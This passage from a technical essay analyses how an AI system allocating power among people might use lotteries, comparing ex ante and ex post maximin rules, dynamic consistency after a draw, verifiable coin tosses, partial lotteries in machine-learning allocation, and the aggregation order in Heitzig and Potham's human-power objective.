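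Mongin proved that no other method avoids the problem within expected utility theory. Suppose two people and society all satisfy the theory's axioms for uncertainty, society respects unanimity, and the two people agree on the ranking of at least one pair of options. If their utility functions differ, their probabilities must be identical. The problem remains even if society's rationality is weakened to statewise dominance. Shared probabilities reconcile the ex ante and ex post criteria only for weighted sums, so the two maximin rules can still conflict.

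Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues propose a repair, which is to respect unanimity about an option only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of its possible results. Mongin and Pivato show how this can fail. Suppose everyone initially gives three possible states probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. An option pays both people 100 in the first and third states and nothing in the second. One person then learns that the third state is impossible, and the other learns that the first is. Each is now 96% confident that the option will pay, so they agree on both the option and its odds. But their combined evidence leaves only the second state, in which the option pays nothing. An AI system that receives reports from many people should therefore pool their evidence where it can, because averaging their conclusions in this case would still give 96%.

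Under the ex post rule, the system's choice can depend on how much detail its model leaves out. Mongin and Pivato report an objection by Matthias Hild and colleagues that a final outcome in one description is an uncertain prospect in a more detailed one. If the system's model of the storm specifies that one town will lose power but not which one, Ann and Ben each have an expected 5 bits in that outcome, so B is 5. If the model distinguishes the towns, B is 0, and the system switches from the gamble to the split. More detail can lower B but never raise it, so a system that compares a finely modelled option with a roughly modelled one will tend to favour the rough one.

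### Draws that people can check

Ben can't affect how the system's coin lands, so before the toss he has no power over a result that matters a great deal to him. Whether the toss takes power away from him depends on what would have happened otherwise. If the system would have named someone, he couldn't have affected that choice either. If he and Ann would have argued their cases or reached a deal, the toss removes options he had.

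Suppose people lose c bits of power when they are subject to draws they can't contest. The winner then has 10 − c and the loser still has 0, so the coin's A is 5 − c/2, which beats the split only if c is less than 2. Letting Ann and Ben check the procedure would give them some control without undoing the draw. A right to overturn the result wouldn't solve the problem, because every loser would use it.

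A check on the lottery is useful only if the system fixes the list of claimants and the rule for picking a winner before anyone can predict the result. If the system can calculate the result first, it can choose the winner by changing the order of the names or the seed. It also has to show that it ran only one draw, because secretly tossing the coin a second time whenever Ben won would raise Ann's chance from one half to three quarters.

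A standard technique from cryptography meets these conditions. Ann and Ben each choose a long secret number and publish a fingerprint of it, a code that doesn't reveal the number but would expose any later change. Then both reveal their numbers. Ann wins if the sum is even, and Ben wins if it is odd. As long as Ben chose his number at random and kept it secret, neither Ann nor the system can have rigged the result. The rules need to penalise anyone who refuses to reveal their number after seeing that they have lost.

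Many separate fair draws can still treat someone badly. With five independent coin tosses, a person has a 1 in 32 chance of losing every time, so about 31,000 people in a million would. *Randomized Online Fair Division* describes an algorithm that limits this bad luck by coordinating the draws. It keeps a record for each person and each range of value, and the person receives exactly one of every k consecutive goods that reach that record. This makes the process easier to predict, because someone who has missed the first k − 1 goods in a group of k is certain to receive the next one.

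### Randomising decisions made by machine learning

Employers, hospitals and welfare agencies already use machine learning to rank people for scarce places, and they usually accept those with the highest scores. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that many of these decisions should involve a lottery. Their first reason comes from Broome, who held that a stronger claim should bring a better chance but shouldn't completely override a weaker one. They add that a fixed cut-off treats uncertain predictions as if they were certain. They also worry about people whom every institution rejects. They report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor's hiring tools, so one model's mistake can lead many employers to reject the same person.

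In response to an objection by the philosopher Brad Hooker, Jain and colleagues concede that a lottery open to everyone could be very unfair, for example if a patient with a 1% chance of surviving with a kidney won it over a patient with a 99% chance. They therefore propose partial lotteries, in which the strongest candidates get places outright and only those near the cut-off enter the draw.

One test of partial lotteries used Swiss data about unemployed people, where the aim was to assist those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Choosing the top quarter by predicted risk was right about 63% of the time, and drawing lots for half of the places lowered this by only 0.8%. In a simulation with more than two institutions, a partial lottery that lowered expected accuracy by 2% cut by over 20% the share of people whom every institution rejected. The proposal excludes criminal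 trials, because a defendant's guilt doesn't depend on how other defendants compare.

Neither maximin rule recommends a partial lottery for a single allocation. If a place is worth 10 bits, everyone who misses out is left with 0. People too far below the cut-off to enter the draw therefore expect 0, so A is 0. The ex ante rule would give everybody the same chance regardless of their claims, which is open to Hooker's objection. B is 0 however the places are allocated, as long as there are more people than places. Over many allocations, B can rise as the wins spread across more people, so a supporter of the ex post rule has most reason to accept the argument about repeated rejection.

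A sequel, *Allocation Multiplicity* (Jain, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used semi-synthetic hospital data to test whether institutions could get the same benefit by using different models that are equally accurate. Two selections made by such models treated the same patient alike about 95% of the time, compared with about 75% for two selections drawn from all equally useful ones. In one setting, 10% to 30% of qualified patients were never selected by any model, depending on how the researchers generated the models. In three of the four settings, drawing lots near the cut-off varied the selections more than any of the model-switching methods did. It lowered accuracy by between about 0.1 and 2 percentage points.

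Vredenburgh (2025), in *Fairness and randomness in decision-making*, also uses Broome's account to argue that lotteries are sometimes fairer than cut-offs, and rejects the view that they should only break exact ties. Research funders such as the Swiss National Science Foundation have adopted partial lotteries, but these can have sharp cut-offs of their own. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) points out that if a small change to one review can sharply change a candidate's chances, the lottery brings back the arbitrariness it was meant to remove.

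Taking whichever solution a program happens to find is no substitute for a designed lottery. In kidney exchange, patients with incompatible donors swap donors with one another, and many sets of swaps can be equally good. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (2026) found that without explicit randomisation, the chances of being included can be highly unfair. Setting the probabilities by ex ante leximin substantially improved the chances of the hardest-to-match patient-donor pairs.

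## Standing by a draw, and plans that run over time

Suppose the system has tossed its coin and Ann has won, but it has not yet given her the 10 bits. If it recalculates before acting, favouring Ann now has an A of 0, because Ben can no longer win. The split has an A of 4 and a new toss has an A of 5, so a system that follows the ex ante rule tosses again. Whoever wins the next toss, the same reasoning applies, so the system keeps tossing and never helps anyone.

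Shrinking the prize with each toss would stop the system only when there was little left to win. Suppose the split is unavailable and every toss after the first reduces the prize by 1 bit. Handing over the prize always scores 0, while another toss scores half of what would remain, so the system keeps tossing until the prize is down to 1 bit.

### Why the ex post rule has no such problem

An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later step, it carries out the plan it judged best at the start. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson distinguish three ways to handle a plan that looks worse halfway through. A myopic agent does whatever seems best at each moment, like the system that keeps tossing. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. A resolute agent carries out the original plan.

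Suppose the system can toss only once and can't bind itself to the result. After the coin lands, it would rather split its help (4) than favour the winner (0). A sophisticated system that follows the ex ante rule foresees this and chooses the split without tossing, so it makes the same choice as a system that follows the ex post rule.

Under the ex post rule, the split scores 4 and every other option scores 0, both before and after the toss. *When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) explains why rules of this form are consistent. The ex post rule is linear in the probabilities, so if two plans differ only in what the system does once Ann has won, the toss changes the size of the gap between their scores but not which score is higher. The ex ante rule lacks this property, because what Ben would have received if Ann had lost affects whose expected power is lowest.

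The name "ex post" can mislead here because it suggests judging afterwards. Adler and Sanchirico (2006) stress in *Inequality and Uncertainty* that both approaches apply at the moment of choice. They suggest "expected social welfare" as a better name for the ex post approach and "expected individual well-being" for the ex ante approach.

Even if it is consistent, a system following the ex post rule may keep tossing. Without the split, every option has a B of 0, so the score gives no reason either to toss again or to stop. Ex post leximin would stop the system as soon as another toss would leave the winner with less, because it ranks (0, 10) above (0, 9).

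### The parent who has already tossed

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) defended people who violate the independence axiom against the charge that they cannot keep to a plan. His example is a mother with two children and a treat she can't divide. She would rather toss a coin than give it to either child outright. She tosses, and her daughter wins. Her son points out that, by her own preferences, she would do better to toss again, but she replies that he has had his chance.

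The son assumes that a choice should depend only on what can still happen, a view decision theorists call consequentialism. Machina rejects it because the son and his sister both bore a risk, and that risk still counts when their mother hands over the treat.

Bradley and Stefánsson add that a second toss would spoil the fairness of the first. If the mother tosses again whenever her daughter wins, her son's overall chance is three quarters and her daughter's is one quarter. The same holds for Ann and Ben if we score the whole plan from before the toss. In each of these plans, the system favours Ben if he wins:

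| If Ann wins the toss, the system | Ann's expected power | Ben's expected power | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours Ann | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Tosses again and follows the result | 2.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Splits its help | 2 | 7 | 2 |

Standing by the draw therefore scores highest of these plans under the ex ante rule. Tossing again regardless of who wins would also score 5, but it would make the first toss pointless.

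Bradley and Stefánsson also consider a harder case, in which an agent can give a good to one person outright or toss a coin between two others, at a small cost to the winner. Once the coin has landed, nobody's future chances depend on it, and giving the good to the first person would avoid the cost. A sophisticated agent might therefore never toss. Bradley and Stefánsson answer that a chance can benefit people in itself, even if they lose, and that ignoring the result would destroy this benefit. A sophisticated agent who values chances in this way can foresee that it will still have a reason to follow the coin. Another possible reason they mention is that the winner now owns the good and the other person no longer has a claim to it.

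A measure of power taken after the toss leaves out both reasons. If the system favours Ann, Ben has 0 bits whether or not he had a chance of being favoured. Designers would have to expand what the system measures to include the value of a past chance or a duty to respect the winner's claim.

Some philosophers, including Gustafsson (2022) in *Money-Pump Arguments*, reject resolute choice altogether. One reason to be wary of it is that past expectations can override present needs. Suppose a plan gives Ann an expected 4 bits and Ben an expected 6, and then an event with a probability of one in a thousand occurs. The system can now give either 0.1 bits to Ann or 10 bits to Ben. Its choice can change their original expectations by at most a hundredth of a bit, so Ann's stays lower and only a gain for her can raise A. A resolute system therefore gives her the 0.1 bits, even if the event has left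 her with 9 bits and Ben with none.

Border and Segal (1994) proved in *Dynamic Consistency Implies Approximately Expected Utility Preferences* that, even under Machina's definition of consistency, an agent with smooth preferences comes arbitrarily close to maximising expected utility after a sufficiently unlikely event. Maximin isn't smooth, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly, but the example has the same structure, because after the rare event the system maximises only Ann's expected power.

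### What the system has to remember

After the draw, the system has the same options as before it. If its description of the situation covers only those options, it can't distinguish a case it has already decided from a new one. It needs a record of what the draw was for, who took part and who won. A copy or a successor needs the same record, or it will hold the draw again.

The system needs more than the record, because it could remember that Ann won and still calculate that a new toss scores 5. It also has to score the plan from the time it was made, counting the branch that did not occur. It then has no reason to avoid learning the result. In the earlier case of the sealed record, it could open the record, read Ben's name and keep to its plan.

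Alternatively, the system can make the draw binding, for example by giving control of the prize to a separate program that delivers it to the winner and accepts no further instructions. Trautmann and Wakker (2010), in *Process Fairness and Dynamic Consistency*, argue that organisations can bind people to a draw in this way, for example when a team has to assign an attractive task that only one member can do. They conclude that people who care about fair chances may abandon their plan unless they take past risks into account or some device enforces it.

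A binding device is less flexible than a record, because the system can't revise its choice once the device has released the prize. If the system learns after the toss that Ann already has 10 bits from another source, it may have good reason to help Ben. Andreoni and colleagues note that a consistent agent can revise a choice in response to news that the original plan didn't cover. Ann's win isn't news of that kind, since the plan already specified what to do if she won.

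### What people do after a draw

Trautmann and Wakker expected people to judge the process before a draw and the outcome after it, and said that nobody had explicitly tested for the resulting inconsistency. Andreoni and colleagues later tested for it with 702 subjects in a series of experiments at the University of California, San Diego. In each task, a lottery with 20 tickets decided which of two poor Kenyan families would receive a $10 donation. A computer had already assigned ten tickets, and the subject divided the other ten.

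If the computer gave eight tickets to family A and two to family B, most subjects evened out the chances by giving two of their own tickets to A and eight to B. Some then learned that the winning ticket was one of theirs, though not which one, and unexpectedly got a chance to change their division. Many switched to five tickets each. Switching looks fair at that point, but a policy of always switching gives A a 65% chance of winning overall, because A keeps its advantage whenever one of the computer's tickets wins.

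In the group that had seen only decisions made before the draw, subjects revised 68.3% of their choices, and 78.9% of subjects revised at least one. Most revisions (71.1%) were to an even split. Across the four main groups, subjects moved from equal overall chances to an even split of their own tickets in 44.3% of cases, and kept equal overall chances in 17.2%. Experience with both kinds of decision didn't remove the pattern. Many subjects also had firm preferences about their first division. Nearly half the time, they refused to give all their tickets to the family they had favoured less, even when doing so would have raised the donation from $10 to $15.

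The researchers let 72 subjects give up the chance to revise, to find out whether they regarded their reversals as mistakes. Someone who wants equal overall chances but knows that they tend to abandon that aim should want to commit. Subjects chose commitment 40.6% of the time and flexibility 30.2% of the time, and were indifferent the rest of the time. But those who chose commitment were mostly subjects who didn't need it. Subjects who had never revised in the earlier rounds chose it more than 65% of the time, perhaps to avoid answering twice. Those who had always moved from equal overall chances to an even split chose commitment only 17% of the time and flexibility more than half the time.

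Another 46 subjects had to say in advance what to do if the winning ticket turned out to be one of theirs. Of these instructions, 57% called for an even split and 16% kept the overall chances equal. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude to fairness is to prefer a simple rule, such as evening out whatever inequality chance has produced, and to apply it afresh in each situation. In a survey afterwards, subjects who had switched typically explained both choices as giving the families an equal chance.

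The experiment is good evidence that many people don't reason like Machina's mother. It doesn't show that they would take a prize away from someone who had won it, because no family had yet won when the subjects revised their choices. The subjects also had nothing at stake and had made the families no promise. Still, an AI system that learned fairness from judgements like these, one step at a time, would probably learn to reopen its draws. The people it had compensated for a poor start would then lose part of that compensation.

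### Planning over many steps

Most AI systems that plan have to choose a long series of actions. A standard model represents the world as a set of states. In each state s, the system picks an action a, which determines how much power each person has in that period and the probabilities of the next state. The ex ante rule is fairly easy to apply to long-run totals in this model, because a person's expected total depends only on how often, in expectation, the system takes each action in each state.

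Let x(s, a) be that expected frequency, with later periods counting slightly less, and let pᵢ(s, a) be person i's power in that period. The system then solves the following problem:

maximise z, subject to

Σ x(s, a) pᵢ(s, a) ≥ z for every person i

Σₐ x(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s, a) for every state s′

x(s, a) ≥ 0

The first condition makes z the lowest expected total. The second requires that the system be in state s′ only as often as it starts there, with probability μ(s′), or arrives from another state, with probability P(s′ | s, a). The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Everything is linear in x and z, so this is a linear program, which standard software can solve even when it is very large. In each state s, the system then picks action a with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x over all actions in that state.

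For a single choice between Ann and Ben, the solution is x = ½ for favouring each of them and 0 for the split, with z = 5. The optimal plan may therefore need to randomise. With n people, some optimal plan randomises in at most n − 1 states, so two people need at most one. This is because every state needs one action, and each person's condition after the first adds at most one more.

If a single action delivers the help, choosing it at random and carrying it out are the same step, so the system can't reconsider in between. If the help takes weeks, the system has to keep using its original solution, because solving the program again halfway through, from the current state, could bring back the endless coin tossing.

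The ex post rule needs a different method, because the lower of two totals is not the sum of the lower figures in each period. Suppose a storm on the first day leaves either Ann or Ben with 10 bits and the other with 0, with equal probability. On the second day, the system can give 10 bits to one of them. If it tosses a coin, each person expects an average of 5 bits a day, but half the time the same person gets the 10 bits on both days, so B is 2.5. To guarantee that both average 5, the system has to know who got 0 on the first day and give that person the 10 bits.

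Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error to pursue several goals, have names for the two orders. A scalarisation function turns a list of returns, one for each goal, into a single score. Applying it to the average returns gives *scalarised expected returns*, and averaging the scores of individual runs gives *expected scalarised returns*. If each person's power is a goal and the function is the minimum, these are A and B respectively. Tossing the coin and helping the loser are equally good by A, but helping the loser is better by B.

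To maximise B, the system can add each person's running total to its description of the state and award the whole score at the end. It then needs no random actions, but the number of possible states can become enormous. If it helps one person a day for 30 days, the help can be divided between two people in 31 ways, and among ten people in about 212 million.

Running totals don't make the ex ante rule consistent, though. Suppose that on the second day the system can give either 10 bits to the first day's winner or only 2 to the loser. The table shows average daily power over the two days.

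| Plan for the second day | Winner's average | Loser's average | A before the storm | B before the storm | Both scores after the storm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help the winner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Help the loser | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Before the storm, the ex ante rule favours helping the winner, since either person could win. After the storm, it favours helping the loser, even though the system has counted everything each person has received. To keep favouring the winner, the system would also have to count the chance the loser had. The ex post rule favours helping the loser throughout.

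### When the gap closes

As the case of daily tosses showed, B moves towards A when the system tosses a fresh coin every period. It does so slowly:

| Periods | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 5 | about 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 5 | about 4.96 |

After N periods, the gap is roughly 4/√N bits, so halving it takes four times as many periods. The gap shrinks much more slowly if many people are in the draw. With 1,000 people and one winner per period, the lowest total stays at 0 until everyone has won, which takes about 7,500 periods on average.

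Taking turns is faster, giving everyone a share within 1,000 periods, and the system needs a coin only to decide who goes first. But the system also has to keep track of whose turn it is, and Ann has to be sure that Ben's turn will end. Trautmann and Wakker suggest that contracts can keep people in such arrangements while they do the less attractive tasks, provided they gain in the long run.

None of this helps if the first loss is permanent, since B then stays at 0. Even a small risk of permanent loss can bring back the conflict between the rules. Suppose Ann and Ben take turns for 100 periods, and anyone who misses a turn has a 1% risk of never regaining power. If that happens, the other person gets all the remaining turns. The chance that both keep their power throughout is only about 37%. A is still almost 5, but B is about 3.2. If a split of 4 bits each carries no such risk, the ex post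 rule favours the split and the ex ante rule favours taking turns.

An AI system should therefore have good evidence that a loss is reversible before it treats a series of draws as a way of sharing power. Someone without power may also be unable to insist on their next turn. If Ann's 10 bits include control over the system, she may be able to cancel Ben's turn, and his loss, which was supposed to last one period, would become permanent.

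### Worst off now, or over a lifetime

Taking turns leaves somebody with 0 bits in every period, although everyone averages 5. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the least powerful person is the one with the least power at the moment or the one with the least over a lifetime. Averaging over time, like averaging over realisations, can come before or after the minimum. If pᵢ(t) is person i's power in period t, there are three scores:

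A = minᵢ E[average over t of pᵢ(t)]

B = E[minᵢ of the average over t of pᵢ(t)]

C = E[average over t of minᵢ pᵢ(t)]

C is never higher than B, and B is never higher than A. For turn-taking over an even number of periods, A and B are 5 and C is 0. For the split, all three are 4. A system that protects whoever is worst off at each moment therefore chooses the split, even though taking turns would give both people more over their lifetimes at no risk to either.

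C has a practical advantage because the minimum power in each period can serve as an ordinary additive reward. The system needs no running totals or random actions, and its plans are dynamically consistent. Designers might adopt C for convenience without noticing that they had also rejected turn-taking.

The lifetime view is more plausible when people can make up for a bad period later. Someone who can't use a meeting room today loses little if their turn comes tomorrow. Applying C literally to power at each moment also gives absurd results in a large population, because somebody is always asleep or under anaesthetic, so the minimum would be close to 0 whatever the system did. Measuring what people can bring about over the coming months would avoid this, since someone who is asleep tonight can still act tomorrow.

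The momentary view is stronger when a decision can't wait. If Ben has no power during the month when others decide whether to demolish his home, having twice as much power the next month doesn't give him a say in that decision. A lifetime average treats the two months as interchangeable, even though he can't choose to keep his home in the second month.

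## How one published human-power objective orders its averages

A system that plans for several people over many uncertain steps has to combine their power across people, periods and realisations in some order. The objective that Heitzig and Potham published in August 2026 combines people first, then periods, then realisations. This order puts it on the ex post side, but it is far from ex post maximin with the settings they have tried in an experiment. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presented a forerunner with much the same formulas in different symbols.

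### From one person's goals to everyone's long-term power

In this objective, a goal is a set of states of the world that a person might want to reach. The person's capability C for a goal g in state s is the probability that they reach it if they pursue it, discounted for delay:

C(s, g) = 1 if s is in g

C(s, g) = 0 if s is a final state outside g

C(s, g) = γₕ × E[C(s′, g)] otherwise

Here s′ is the next state and γₕ is a discount factor below 1. The system calculates C from a model of how people act, including their mistakes, so an option that someone would probably fail to use adds little to C.

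Individual power I adds up a person's capabilities over all the goals they might have:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

As before, a sure choice among k goals is worth log₂ k bits. The parameter ζ is above 1, which favours reliable options, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. With ζ = 2, a choice between two coin tosses with four different possible outcomes in total is worth 0 bits, because 4 × (½)² = 1 and log₂ 1 = 0.

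Present aggregate power P combines the people in one state:

P(s) = −log₂ Σᵢ 2^(−ξ Iᵢ(s))

The parameter ξ controls aversion to inequality. When ξ is 1, P depends on the sum of the reciprocals of people's numbers of options, so doubling someone's options raises P much more when they have few. For two people whose options are measured in bits, (4, 4) gives a P of 3 and (10, 3) gives 2.99, so P ranks (4, 4) slightly higher, as maximin does. But P ranks (10, 3.1) above (4, 4), while any maximin rule would rank it below.

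Heitzig and Potham prove that if k is at most 2^ξ − 1, no increase for k others who start at 1 bit each can offset reducing one person from 1 bit to 0. When ξ is 1, this protects a person's last binary choice against one other person's gain, however large. It doesn't protect that choice against gains by two others, because P goes up if each of them rises from 1 bit to more than 2.

The next step combines the periods of one trajectory, a complete sequence of states from time t onwards:

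T = −log₂ Σᵤ γᵣ^(u−t) 2^(−η P(sᵤ))

Here γᵣ is the system's own discount factor, and a positive η makes the system prefer power that is even over time. Long-term aggregate power L then combines the possible trajectories:

L = −log₂ E[2^(−ρT)]

A positive ρ makes the system averse to uncertainty. The 2025 version has no ρ, which amounts to setting it to 1.

It is easier to calculate with 2^(−L), which can be called the cost of a policy. A lower cost is better. For a decision that affects a single period, the cost is

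E[(Σᵢ 2^(−ξ Iᵢ))^(ηρ)]

The sum over people is inside the expectation, which is the ex post order.

### People before chance, or chance before people

In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe an alternative, L′. It first works out each person's long-term power, averaging over that person's possible futures, and only then combines people:

Lᵢ = −log₂ E[(Σᵤ γᵢ^(u−t) 2^(−η Iᵢ(sᵤ)))^ρ]

L′ = −log₂ Σᵢ 2^(−ξ Lᵢ)

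This is the ex ante order. For a single period, its cost is

Σᵢ (E[2^(−ηρ Iᵢ)])^ξ

Both formulas apply directly to Ann and Ben. In their 2025 experiment, Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 and η to 1.1. The table gives the scores for those settings, with ρ at 1. It also gives the scores for L′ with ξ raised to 2.

| Policy | L | L′ | L′ with ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, 4 bits each | 3.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 |
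| Favour Ann, 10 bits and 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fair coin between Ann and Ben | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

L ranks the coin no higher than favouring Ann. No settings would change this, because L treats Ann and Ben alike and satisfies an independence axiom across uncertain trajectories, the combination that Diamond objected to in Harsanyi. L′ can rank the coin higher, but only if ξ is above 1. With ξ at 1, L′ adds up one term per person, each linear in the probabilities, so moving a chance of losing from Ben to Ann doesn't change the total. A designer who replaced L with L′ to give people fair chances would also have to raise ξ from its 2025 setting.

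Heitzig and Potham give four reasons for choosing L and call them pragmatic:

- P is a measure of everyone's power at one moment, which makes it possible to reason about the balance between generations or between humanity and AI.
- −2^(−ηP) can serve as a reward for each step, so standard reinforcement learning methods may be able to find a policy.
- P and L together can set a limit within which the system assists whoever it currently works for. For example, it could rule out actions that it expects to lower aggregate power in the long run.
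- Economists who study growth and climate usually combine people first and then time. Welfare philosophers more often do the reverse.

These are sensible engineering reasons, but none of them addresses whether someone who loses has a complaint about the result or about their chances. The appendix compares "humans, then time" with "time, then humans", and uncertainty moves along with time, so the choice between ex ante and ex post is a side effect of the choice about where to put time. The third use is also bad for whoever is unlucky. If naming Ben and drawing lots have the same L, a limit based on L permits both or neither, and a system that works for Ann could name Ben whenever both are permitted.

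### Both maximin rules as limits

Each of the two maximin rules is a limiting case of one of the papers' formulas, though neither paper derives the rules this way. The single-period case is the simplest place to start.

For L, suppose that ξ is large. The person with the least power then dominates the sum over people, and P is close to ξ times the lowest power. Suppose also that the product ξηρ is small. Then 2^(−ηρP) is almost a straight line in P, and averaging it over realisations has the same effect as averaging P itself. Together these give

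L ≈ ξηρ × E[minᵢ Iᵢ]

which is B times a constant. So L ranks policies as ex post maximin does when ξ is large and η is so small that their product is small too, for instance with ξ at 100 and η at 0.0001.

For L′, suppose that η is small. Each Lᵢ is then close to ηρ times person i's expected power. If ξ is large enough for ξηρ to be large as well, the person with the lowest expected power dominates the sum, and

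L′ ≈ ξηρ × minᵢ E[Iᵢ]

which is A times a constant. It isn't enough for ξ to be large here. If η shrank so fast that ξη became small, L′ would simply rank policies by total expected power. With ρ at 1, the cases are as follows.

| Settings | L ranks policies by | L′ ranks policies by |
|---|---|---|
| ξ large, ξη small | Expected lowest power (B) | Total expected power |
| η small, ξη large | Lowest power in any possible realisation | Lowest expected power (A) |
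| ξ = η = 1 | Expected sum of 2^(−I), lower being better | The same |

In the last row, L and L′ coincide over any number of periods, provided that everyone has the same discount factor. Both are then the sum, over people and periods, of the expected value of 2^(−I), and the order of adding and averaging makes no difference. This is Harsanyi's weighted sum with −2^(−I) in place of utility. The 2025 settings differ from this case only in having η at 1.1, so they are very close to the point where ex ante and ex post no longer differ, and far from either maximin rule. The 2025 version by Heitzig and Potham requires η to be above 1 and ξ to be at least 1, which excludes both limits. The 2026 version requires only that both parameters be positive.

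Ex post maximin and L disagree when the split is poor. Suppose the split gives Ann and Ben s bits each. Ex post maximin prefers the split to favouring one of them whenever s is above 0, but L prefers it only when s is above roughly 1/ξ, or 1 bit with the 2025 settings. With those settings, L′ has almost the same threshold, about 0.9 bits. If the split gives 4 bits each, L′ would toss the coin, as ex ante maximin does, only if η were below about 0.12.

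Heitzig and Potham get a similar result in an example where the system can divide a resource between two people, and a share m gives a person m² bits of power. If ξ and η are 1, the system gives everything to one person, who has 1 bit while the other has 0, although an equal division would give each of them a quarter of a bit. Equal division scores higher than giving everything to one person only when ξ is above about 3.5. They also show that the system divides the resource equally if power rises linearly with a person's share, or more slowly.

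A designer who wanted more protection for the least powerful might raise ξ and leave η as it is. Heitzig and Potham describe a larger ξ as giving that protection. In L, though, ξ also affects how the system treats risk. If Ann is the only person, L depends on the product ξηρ alone, and with the 2025 settings an even chance of 10 bits or 0 is worth about 0.91 bits for certain. Raising ξ to 2 lowers this to about 0.45 bits. As ξ rises further, L approaches Gustafsson's Strict Maximin. L′ separates the attitude to inequality from the attitude to risk, because ξ does not affect how it ranks prospects for one person.

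This caution also applies when everyone shares the same fate. Suppose there is an even chance that Ann and Ben both get 9 bits or both get 1 bit. L with the 2025 settings ranks any certain amount above 1.9 bits each higher than this gamble, while Fleurbaey's criterion values the gamble at 5 bits each.

Over several periods, L in the first row of the table tends to the expected average of the lowest power in each period, which is the score that gives no credit for taking turns. L′ in the second row tends to the lowest expected lifetime average, which does give credit for taking turns. Neither formula yields the lifetime version of B, which would combine each person's periods first, then people, and then realisations.

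### One certain loser or a shared risk

L with the 2025 settings treats correlated losses differently from either maximin rule. Suppose Ann and Ben have 1 bit each and may lose it. The sum Σ 2^(−I) is 1 if nobody loses, 1.5 if one does and 2 if both do. With η at 1.1, the costs are:

| Pattern | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One of them loses for certain | 1.5^1.1 | 1.562 |
| Each faces a separate 50% risk | ¼ × 1 + ½ × 1.5^1.1 + ¼ × 2^1.1 | 1.567 |
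| Both face the same 50% risk | ½ × 1 + ½ × 2^1.1 | 1.572 |

So L ranks the single loser slightly higher, while ex post maximin ranks it lower. L gives the first row the same score whether the loser is certain to be Ben or is chosen by a fair coin.

For a single period, ξ does not affect the direction of this preference. The sum rises by the same amount with each person who loses, so the direction depends only on the exponent ηρ. If ηρ is above 1, a second loss is worse than the first, and the system prefers to avoid joint losses. If it is below 1, the system prefers to concentrate losses in the same realisations, as it must when the objective approaches ex post maximin. If it is exactly 1, the correlation doesn't matter.

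Heitzig and Potham chose an η above 1 for a different purpose, to stop the system from trading power now against power later. They say that if two people each have 1 bit of power in one period and 2 bits in the other, the system should prefer their 1-bit periods to fall at different times. With ρ at 1, the formula adds up periods in the same way as it averages over realisations, so when outcomes are uncertain, the system also prefers one certain loser to an even chance of two or none.

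In Keeney's terms, an exponent above 1 gives catastrophe avoidance and violates risk equity. That looks bad in the small case, where L ranks Ben's certain loss above separate risks for both people, but much better in large ones. Both maximin rules ranked a 99% chance that 1,000 people all lose their 10 bits above the certain loss of one named person. L with the 2025 settings gives the likely catastrophe a penalty of about 1,975 and the single loss a penalty of about 2.1. It ranks a shared risk above one certain loss only when that risk is below about 0.06%, which is slightly more than half an expected loss. This is the difference from maximin that most favours the objective. Most of it comes from adding up losses instead of using only the lowest figure, since with η at exactly 1 the limit would still be 0.1%.

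### Measuring power before or after a draw

Capability is itself a probability, so each person's power already includes a lottery that hasn't happened yet. The amount of power the system measures therefore depends on when it measures, whereas all the calculations so far treat a person's power as fixed once the realisation is fixed.

Suppose a fair draw determines who will have control. The winner can attain either of two goals with certainty, so their power is 1 bit. The loser gets one of the same two outcomes at random, whatever they do. With ζ at 2 and no discounting, the loser's power is log₂(2 × (½)²) = −1 bit. Heitzig and Potham use cases like the loser's, in which chance alone determines the outcome, to argue for setting ζ to 2.

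Before the draw, each person attains whichever goal they pursue with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = ¾. Each therefore has

log₂(2 × (¾)²) ≈ 0.17 bits

After the draw, one person has 1 bit of power and the other has −1, so each person's expected power is 0. The two calculations use the same draw and differ only in when power is measured.

The timing of the measurement can reverse a decision. A system might have to choose between the draw and a sure option that leaves each person with a single fixed outcome, and so with 0 bits. If it measures power after the draw, ex post maximin scores the draw −1 and rejects it, while ex ante maximin scores both options 0. If it measures power before the draw, both rules score the draw 0.17 and choose it. An ex post rule that measures power early enough is partly an ex ante rule, because C has already averaged over the realisations.

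Power calculated before a chance event isn't always higher than power calculated after it. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two outcomes a person gets, and they can't influence anything. Before the toss, each goal has a probability of ½, so their power is −1 bit. After the toss, one outcome is certain, and their power is 0 bits.

The size of the effect depends on which goals count. Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to lie in at least one possible goal, so that everyone always has at least one attained goal and nobody's power is negative. If one such goal stays attained throughout the draw, each person's power is 1.087 bits before the draw and an expected 1.085 bits after it, so the difference almost disappears.

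Without that extra goal, L gives some value to a fair draw, but only until the draw is held. If the system names the loser at once, Ann has 1 bit and Ben has −1 in the next period, and the penalty for that period is 2.74 with the 2025 settings. If a draw at the end of that period chooses the loser instead, each has 0.17 bits until then, and the penalty is 1.88. The penalties in later periods are the same either way. L therefore ranks the draw higher, but only because it delays the outcome. A longer delay would rank higher still, which gives the system a reason to postpone the draw, and possibly a reason to reopen one that is over.

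When the system makes a random choice and carries it out in a single step, even this value is missing, because its policy compares actions by the L of the states they lead to, and in those states somebody has already lost.

### Random choices that aren't fair draws

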